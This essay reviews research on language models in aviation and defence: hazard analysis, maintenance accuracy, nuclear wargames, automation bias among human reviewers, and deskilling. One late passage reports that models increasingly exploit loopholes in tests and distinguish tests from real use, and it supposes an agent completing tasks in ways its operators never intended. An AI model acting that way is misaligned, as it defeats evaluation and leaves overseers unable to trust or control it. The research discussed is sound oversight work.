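Safety engineers use structured methods to work out what could go wrong with a design. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each quantity in the system. For a fuel line, they would consider no flow, too much flow and reverse flow, and trace the causes and consequences of each. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the system's commands and consider how each could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or never came. For example, commanding reverse thrust is normal on the runway but could be catastrophic during the climb.

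The published results are mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and found only 19 to 37 per cent of the generated scenarios valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA. But in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy for their own software, which they tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since filling gaps in an analysis and tracing its links is probably easier than producing one from scratch.

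A model can be useful even if a low percentage of its scenarios are valid. Suppose that it proposes 100 scenarios and 30 are valid. An engineer loses an afternoon rejecting the other 70, but that is worthwhile if one of the 30 is a dangerous failure that the team had overlooked. The number of real hazards the model leaves out matters more, but nobody can measure it before the system enters service, because nobody has a complete list of the hazards. Siddique argues that this is one reason why benchmarks suit programming better than safety engineering. Another is that experts legitimately disagree. He writes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system.

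Models also seem better at thinking of hazards than at estimating how likely they are. Siddique cites work by Collier and colleagues in which models performed adequately on the creative part of the job but struggled with numerical risk assessments. This is a serious limitation in aviation, where engineers have to show that a design meets the one-in-a-billion target.

Siddique mainly worries that engineers who start from a model's list will search less widely beyond it, so he suggests they might write their own list first and then ask the model what they missed. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, but the suggestion makes sense for a tool that produces many ideas of uneven quality.

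### A wrong number in a repair

Maintenance is a natural use for language models because technicians spend much of their time searching manuals. In *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, Claude Opus 4 had the best overall score on the reasoning questions, at 63.8 per cent. Scores varied widely between aircraft. QwQ-32B, a smaller Chinese model, got 74 per cent on one set of Airbus A320 questions but only 48 per cent on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (January 2025) tested models on building aircraft, and scores were lower. The two best models got just over 52 per cent on assembly, and scores on materials were lower still.

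These averages don't show which mistakes would matter. If an answer names the wrong manual chapter, the technician loses a few minutes opening it and seeing that it covers something else. An invented number can cause more harm because nothing about it looks wrong.

Suppose that a technician asks a model how tightly to fasten a 10-millimetre steel bolt in a bracket. The manual specifies 40 newton-metres of torque. The model answers 20, in a clear sentence with the right units and the right part number. Tightening a bolt stretches it slightly, and the stretched bolt clamps the parts together. The clamping force is roughly

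*F* = *T* ÷ (*K* × *d*),

where *T* is the torque, *d* is the bolt's diameter in metres and *K* is a friction factor, about 0.2 for dry steel. The correct torque gives 40 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 20,000 newtons. The invented one gives 10,000.

Suppose that on every flight a load pulling the bracket away builds up to 20,000 newtons. While the parts stay pressed together, they absorb most of the load. If the bolt takes a fifth of it, the force in a correctly tightened bolt rises by 4,000 newtons and then falls again. But the loose joint opens when the load reaches 12,500 newtons. The bolt then carries the whole load, so by the peak the force in it has risen from 10,000 to 20,000 newtons.

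The swing in force is therefore 2.5 times as large, and repeated swings cause metal fatigue. If a bolt's life falls with the cube of the swing, a common engineering assumption, this one will break after about a sixteenth of the expected number of flights. A torque of 80 newton-metres would damage the bolt sooner, because it would produce a force of 40,000 newtons, enough to permanently stretch a common grade of steel bolt of this size.

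Even if the technician does everything else correctly, the wrench will click at 20, and an inspector who compares its setting with the number on the work card will find that they match. Nobody will notice the mistake unless someone opens the manual. Software that copies the figure from the manual and displays the page beside it would prevent this kind of invented figure, though it could still retrieve the page for a similar bolt.

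### Simulated nuclear crises

Military planning has no set of correct answers to check models against, so researchers test them in wargames and compare their choices. In an early test in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play simulated nations. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some games ended in nuclear use.

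*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's actions directly. The models also failed to reflect the differences in background and personal preference that the researchers specified for the players.

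In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and to simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action at random with a more violent one.

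At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, although in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other two models, usually because it held back. In games with a deadline it became far more aggressive and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that he used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios could have contributed.

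His transcripts also suggest that a model's expressions of confidence or doubt are poor guides to whether it is right. In one 12-turn game, Claude was winning on turn 11, and its assessment was that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude's reasoning included a warning that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but it escalated to the same kind of threat that turn. These individual examples don't measure how well confidence matches accuracy, and in open-ended games Claude's forecasts were fairly close on average. But a commander could easily learn to trust a forecaster that is usually accurate and then be badly misled when it is wrong.

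### Why the games disagree

Other researchers have found much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu.

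Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, look for an explanation of the escalation in the training data instead. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express more of their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would have learned from a misleading picture of how leaders decide. Both explanations could be true, since training could make escalation likely and the goals of the game could then trigger it.

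*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict Payne's test. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In crises that could escalate, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of responses, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

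The length of Payne's games accounts for part of the gap. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 47 per cent of games. That is half the rate Payne observed, but it shows how a low rate on a single question can lead to a high risk over a long crisis.

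### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it sometimes chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use and other times chose a non-nuclear option.

Five matching answers in a row is a demanding test, so the 43 per cent figure is less bad than it sounds. If all the questions were alike, a model that gave its usual answer about 85 per cent of the time would produce this figure. But an officer who asks only once gets one clear recommendation, with no sign that asking again might have reversed it.

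Rewording a question can change a language model's advice even when the randomness in its output is removed. Language models pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five earlier models, which wrote advice for a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. For most of them, rewording the prompt at temperature zero, without changing its meaning, could change the advice more than ordinary randomness did. Someone who repeats a question word for word at temperature zero won't see this instability, but two officers who phrase the question differently may still receive different advice.

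Language can have an even larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country was already certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. The launch rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write the analysis in English, and was 37 per cent when the instruction specified Japanese instead.

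Touchent designed the game to reward a launch. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and it did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. His percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike in a realistic briefing. They do show that a prompt writer can unintentionally change a model's advice on a grave question.

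Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask each question repeatedly and report how far the answers agree, and a planning staff could do the same. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions, giving five matching answers in 72 per cent of cases, and it was also the most likely to choose nuclear use. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a single model to weighing meat on a scale that reads a few ounces heavy, where more weighings make the figure more precise but do not correct the error.

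### From a game to a commander's desk

Payne's 95 per cent comes from wargames in which models played leaders with full authority, so it does not measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. A model in real use would write a summary or a list of options for a staff officer, who could ask for more information, consult allies or ignore it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models are more likely to influence the assessments that reach those people, and a wargame in which models make every decision does not test that influence.

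The format of the test also affects the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" as an option to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on conditions, but the original questions had allowed only cooperation or refusal. A working system would also have its own documents, tools and instructions, so it could behave differently from the general-purpose model it uses.

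The games can show that a model's advice is unstable. If a model reverses its recommendation when the wording changes, an adviser built on it may do the same, however artificial the scenario was. Anyone who wants to use the system should then have to show that their version is stable in the conditions where they will use it.

Wargames may also conceal a model's weaknesses. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A model could therefore do well on a test based on a famous crisis because its training data included the outcome, yet still advise a commander poorly in a new crisis.

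The risk increases when a model acts as an agent, carrying out steps itself instead of only giving advice. The second *International AI Safety Report* states that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in developers' tests and to distinguish a test from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find in advance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026). An agent with permission to order parts or assign drones could likewise complete its task in a way its operators never meant to allow.

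### Newer models and tired people

Defenders of these systems can object that most published scores are out of date, because testing, writing and publication take months and developers release new models in the meantime. Even Ghazanfari and colleagues, whose results date from August 2026, tested GPT-5.4 and used a newer model to mark its answers. The hazard analysis results are for ChatGPT-4, which few engineers would choose today. Bengio and colleagues found that models had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

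It is harder to tell how much of that improvement carries over to aviation. The scores of 52 per cent on aircraft assembly and 64 per cent on maintenance came seven months apart, but they are for different questions, so the difference does not measure progress. *CAMB* tested two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on the same questions, and the later one scored 63.4 per cent, up from 62.2. Newer models may score much higher, but the test would have to be run again to find out.

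| Task | Study | Published | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to pilots | Ghazanfari and colleagues | August 2026 | 2.1 out of 5 for correctness | Real controllers' replies |
| Writing traffic scenarios | *AirTrafficGen* | August 2025 | 0 to 0.1 unwanted interactions (best model) | Random scenarios |
| Maintenance reasoning | *CAMB* | August 2025 | 63.8% (best model) | Other models |
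| US–China crisis | *Human vs. Machine* | March 2024 | Agreement on about half of 21 actions | 107 experts |
| Nuclear crisis games | Payne | February 2026 | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | Other models |
| Nuclear policy questions | Jensen and colleagues | August 2026 | Five matching answers on 43% of escalation questions | Other models |

A more serious objection is that people might not do any better. Lamparth and colleagues had experts play the same game as the models, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did. Experts would probably disagree on some of Jensen's questions too, and some might change their answers if asked again a month later. Without human scores, the 43 per cent figure shows that the models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than the people they would advise.

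A model may also replace someone who is exhausted, or do a job that nobody does now. A technician working alone at three in the morning might skip a long search through the manual, and a small manufacturer may have no second engineer to challenge its hazard list. A tool that is right two-thirds of the time could help in such cases, provided that it points to a page the technician can read. It would be far more dangerous if it gave the technician a torque value directly.

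Wargames often have nobody from the adversary's side to play the adversary. Western exercises cannot normally call on the Russian general staff, for example, so a Western officer usually has to guess what Moscow would do. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. A model that plays Russia badly may teach its opponents the wrong lesson, but its decisions do not direct real forces.

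Researchers could directly test whether these systems do better than a tired technician or an officer's guess. For example, they could give night-shift technicians realistic faults on a training aircraft, let half of them use a model, and count how many wrong parts and torque values each group chooses.

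## Does a person who checks the AI catch its mistakes?

Airlines, manufacturers and armed forces usually guard against an AI's mistakes by having a person check its output. This works only if the person notices the mistake, such as an invented torque value or a bad reroute. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people notice errors, and in most experiments people accepted some they had the means to catch.

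### Trusting too much and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors that automation bias produces. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot who relies on the warning system doesn't look at the oil pressure gauge, and misses a loss of pressure that the gauge shows but the system doesn't report. In an error of commission, the person follows an incorrect instruction from the machine. For example, the system reports a fire in a healthy engine, and the pilot shuts the engine down without checking its temperature.

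Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch because they don't appear on the screen. A traffic manager can examine each reroute that SMART proposes, but the list doesn't show any other flights that the software should have proposed rerouting.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's advice even when it is known to be better than one's own judgement. Both faults have led to deaths in air defence. Patriot crews relied on false identifications in 2003, and the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct one in 1988.

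A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation from a machine is not always at fault. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and the reviewer has no independent way to tell which two recommendations are wrong, the best the reviewer can do is accept all of them, but then the review adds nothing to safety. An experiment can show automation bias only if participants have other evidence that would have exposed the error.

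### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which used a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better, and Aviation Today reported that those with it had a much lower response rate.

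Inattention alone does not explain those students' errors. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes a comparison of the same events with and without an automated aid. People without the aid missed the events it got wrong less often, which showed that the aid itself caused errors of omission. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it made no mistake.

The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose people respond correctly to 90 per cent of events without help. With the aid, they respond correctly to 95 per cent of the events it handles properly but only 50 per cent of those it gets wrong. If the aid gets a share *p* of events wrong, it adds 5(1 − *p*) percentage points to the average and subtracts 40*p*, so it raises the average as long as *p* is below one in nine. If each event the aid got wrong mattered ten times as much as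 the others, the limit would fall to about one in 80.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make errors of both omission and commission. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This could mean that a sense of responsibility makes people careful, or that careful people tend to feel responsible.

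The pilots were also likely to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may later sincerely recall that another instrument confirmed the fire. Supervisors therefore need more than reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they check the machine's output.

These experiments used conventional automation from the 1990s, but professionals also make mistakes by following newer systems. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision support system gave them wrong recommendations.

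### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military version of the problem. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, with a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape.

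Each person did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether their answer was right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. In these, people had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, with some features partly or wholly hidden. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer.

The advice varied in three ways, which made eight conditions. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was either correct or incorrect. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. In a ninth condition, respondents got no advice and their first answer stood.

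Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They changed most often after advice from a human when the adviser was fully tested, but more often after advice from an AI when testing was unfinished. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

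Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it in one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

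The rates alone do not establish that interpretation. People with the most AI background changed their answers even less often than the beginners, so by this measure they could look like the most averse group. A change could also be an improvement, since some of the advice was correct. A separate accuracy measure supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes that followed AI advice were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

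Many respondents also had little skill at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser. Reviewers who know their job give up much better judgement when they accept it, so results for the general public may be a poor guide to how they behave.

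### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers less often than this public sample (0.065 against 0.116). Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was fully tested (0.085) as when it was not (0.046), while the public's rates were almost the same (0.117 and 0.114). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

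The paper's tables contain higher rates of change, 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, as shares of all rounds with advice (2,072 for cadets and 6,254 for the public). Kahn and colleagues do not state the denominator for the lower rates, which are about half as large. They may have divided the changes that followed each type of advice by all rounds with advice, instead of only the rounds with that type. The public's lower rates for AI advice (0.121) and human advice (0.111) do add up to 0.23, although the cadets' (0.065 and 0.061) add up to slightly less than 0.14. Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public in either set of figures, so the comparison is safer to use than the rates themselves.

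The researchers measured accuracy only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent).

Those totals appear to include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

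Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of the AI's errors. A cadet who had already mistaken an enemy aircraft for a friendly one had no reason to change the answer when the AI made the same mistake. This did not count as automation bias in the study, but the cadet's final answer was still wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that cadets did better than the public mostly because they recognised more of the aircraft in the first place. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent. The calculation assumes that each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and that nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed. Out of 100 rounds with wrong advice, cadets would start with 23 wrong answers and end with about 31, while the public would start with 48 and end with about 66. Recognising the aircraft would account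 for 25 points of the 35-point gap, and resisting the advice for the other 10.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public (718 of 1,592 rounds). These figures seem to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. If the AI was right in about half of the public's rounds, 718 cases of aversion would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times in ten. It is much more likely that most of them had already given the correct answer and kept it. The two percentages are therefore poor evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

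### Did West Point make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI, and suggest that military education can produce it, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets' greater skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation, because someone who recognises an aircraft has little reason to change their answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This supports their view, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

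The groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the ability to recognise an aircraft does not depend on technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably changed little. But by then the cadets had seen over two years of chatbots making things up, which could have made them more cautious regardless of what West Point taught them. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample, which came from nine countries. West Point also selects its students, so some of the difference may have existed before they arrived.

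The cadets' answers had no consequences for them. They could earn a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Half of them finished in 12 minutes or less, which is too short to test attention over a long shift.

The most important difference from real work is how often the AI was wrong. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, and respondents received no feedback in the real rounds, so nobody could learn from experience to trust the adviser. A system in service would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system make 500 correct identifications in a row may treat the next one differently than a cadet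 in a short survey would.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that officers are especially likely to defer to machines. It did not test errors of omission, because respondents who received no advice could not revise their answers.

### Wrong answers from generative AI

A language model can give a fluent answer to a question that the reviewer would otherwise have left open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when that answer is wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

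In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 17 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for those who could ask the AI. With the AI available, the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent, while the average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76.

The researchers then paid another group 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. People asked the AI slightly less often, and their accuracy with it rose from 10 to 17 per cent, but people without AI got 33 per cent right under the same rules. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many workplace tools. With no money at stake, participants who saw the advice declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent among those who saw none.

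The design exaggerates the harm an ordinary chatbot would do, because the researchers deliberately picked questions it would fail. Participants also had little except their memory to check its answers against. The result is still relevant to aviation and defence, where declining to decide is often the safest choice. A controller can hold an aircraft and an officer can withhold fire while they find out more. They may not wait if an AI's answer makes them feel they already know enough.

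People also skip checks they could make. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions about videos they could watch. When the AI gave false but plausible answers, accuracy fell by 29.1 percentage points for short videos and 32.5 for long ones. Up to 51.3 per cent of participants accepted the AI's answers without checking the video. Their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI helped or misled them.

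In the same experiment, correct AI answers raised accuracy by up to 35 points and cut the time taken by up to a quarter. If both effects applied to every question, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right about half the time. An employer that looked only at average performance could therefore conclude that the AI and the human check were working well, even though people were missing many of the AI's errors.

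People rely less on a model after they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the diagrams it drew. People who saw more errors used it less. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones, though they had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more.

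That matters for reviewers because language models can fail at simple things and succeed at difficult ones. Most people would check the rest of a colleague's work more carefully after the colleague misread a runway number, but the participants did not react this way to the AI's easy mistakes. However, they were not pilots or officers, and drawing diagrams is not safety-critical.

### Twenty errors in a thousand

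Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 4 through, and one who catches 30 per cent lets 14 through. If neither rejects any good recommendations, their approval rates are almost the same.

| Share of errors caught | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 984 |
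| 30% | 6 | 14 | 994 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

Over a year, the weaker reviewer lets through 3,650 more errors than the stronger one. But a supervisor who looks only at approvals sees 98.4 per cent for one reviewer and 99.4 per cent for the other.

Real reviewers will also reject some good recommendations. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 980 correct ones rejects about 20 a day, more than the 16 errors that the stronger reviewer stops. An unnecessary rejection might cause a few minutes of delay in traffic planning, but in air defence it could mean failing to shoot down a real missile. A reviewer therefore has to be right about which recommendations to reject, not just generally suspicious.

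Five technicians working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 144 seconds to review each of 1,000 AI recommendations. If the employer keeps only one of them, that falls to 29 seconds. In 144 seconds, a technician might open the right manual page and check a torque value against it. In 29 seconds, the technician still approves every recommendation, but can probably do little more than read it and decide whether it looks reasonable, which may not expose an invented torque value.

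AI agents give a reviewer more to check because each task can involve many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. It is a position paper, not an experiment, but the arithmetic supports its concern. If each of the 1,000 recommendations came from an agent that took ten steps, the single reviewer would have less than 3 seconds per step.

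### Which remedies work?

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This may be because the training teaches people to question what appears on the screen, and in an omission nothing appears. Judging by the cadets' results, training in the task itself may help more, because someone who already knows the right answer is more likely to notice a wrong one.

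A second reviewer may catch fewer extra errors than employers expect. If two people each missed 14 errors out of 20 and their misses were independent, only about 10 errors would get past both. But Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

Holding people responsible has had mixed results. The pilots in the 1998 study did no better when the researchers made them accountable. Small payments and penalties improved accuracy in the film experiments, but people still did worse than those without AI. People in those experiments lost money immediately for every wrong answer, whereas reviewers in real jobs may not learn about an error for months, if ever.

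The cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about the adviser's accuracy in the experiment. An overall reliability figure also doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who learns that a system is 98 per cent accurate may reasonably decide to check less. It would be more useful to know that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate in clear weather and 80 per cent accurate in thunderstorms, because the reviewer could then spend more time checking recommendations made in storms.

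Research by Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to verify the AI's output independently. Explanations from the AI that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's can encourage independent thought. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision first. Siddique similarly suggests that engineers write their own hazard list before consulting a model. This also offers some protection against omissions, because the engineers start with the situation rather than the model's list.

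The aircraft experiments do not show how much it helps to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Everyone in them did so, so there was no comparison group, and some people still abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice. The method also takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to do the whole job again. An employer with 1,000 recommendations a day might use it for a random sample of 50 and for the few decisions that could cause serious harm.

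A minimum review time is easier to enforce, but its benefits are less certain. In the aircraft task, respondents changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both changed the time limit and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A reviewer can also wait out the required minute without checking anything. The rule's main value may be that it limits staff cuts. At 60 seconds an item, one person can review at most 480 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, so the employer would need at least three reviewers to handle 1,000 per shift.

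Supervisors can measure a reviewer's performance directly by planting errors among the real recommendations. Airport security services already do something similar with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If supervisors planted ten errors a day for five days, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent would find about 40 of the 50, and one who catches 30 per cent would find about 15. That gap is too large to put down to luck, although the two reviewers' approval records differ by only one percentage point.

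Planted errors might also help reviewers stay alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for particular objects missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Ten planted errors a day would raise the error rate in the example only from 2 to 3 per cent, so the benefit would probably be small.

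The software must withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approves, before it reaches an aircraft or a weapon. The planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI makes. If supervisors plant only obvious mistakes, such as a route through closed airspace, a reviewer could catch them all and still approve every torque value that the AI invents.

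## What happens to people's skills when the AI does the work?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it. A technician who has tightened hundreds of similar bolts is more likely to doubt a torque value that an AI has made up. If an AI takes over the work and the technician only checks it, the technician stops gaining that experience and may lose some of what they had. Most of the evidence on deskilling in aviation concerns pilots and conventional autopilots, because airlines have used autopilots for decades and generative AI for only a few years.

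### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the everyday work that prepared them for this.

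One of her examples was moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who have only monitored for years may control the plant like beginners. When the output swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. They are also probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

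Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and did not run an experiment of her own. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument on pilots.

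### Getting back into the loop

Even people who have kept their skills can struggle to take over from a machine, because they first have to work out what is going on. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over after a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

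In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser that later failed. People who had left the decisions to the adviser understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure.

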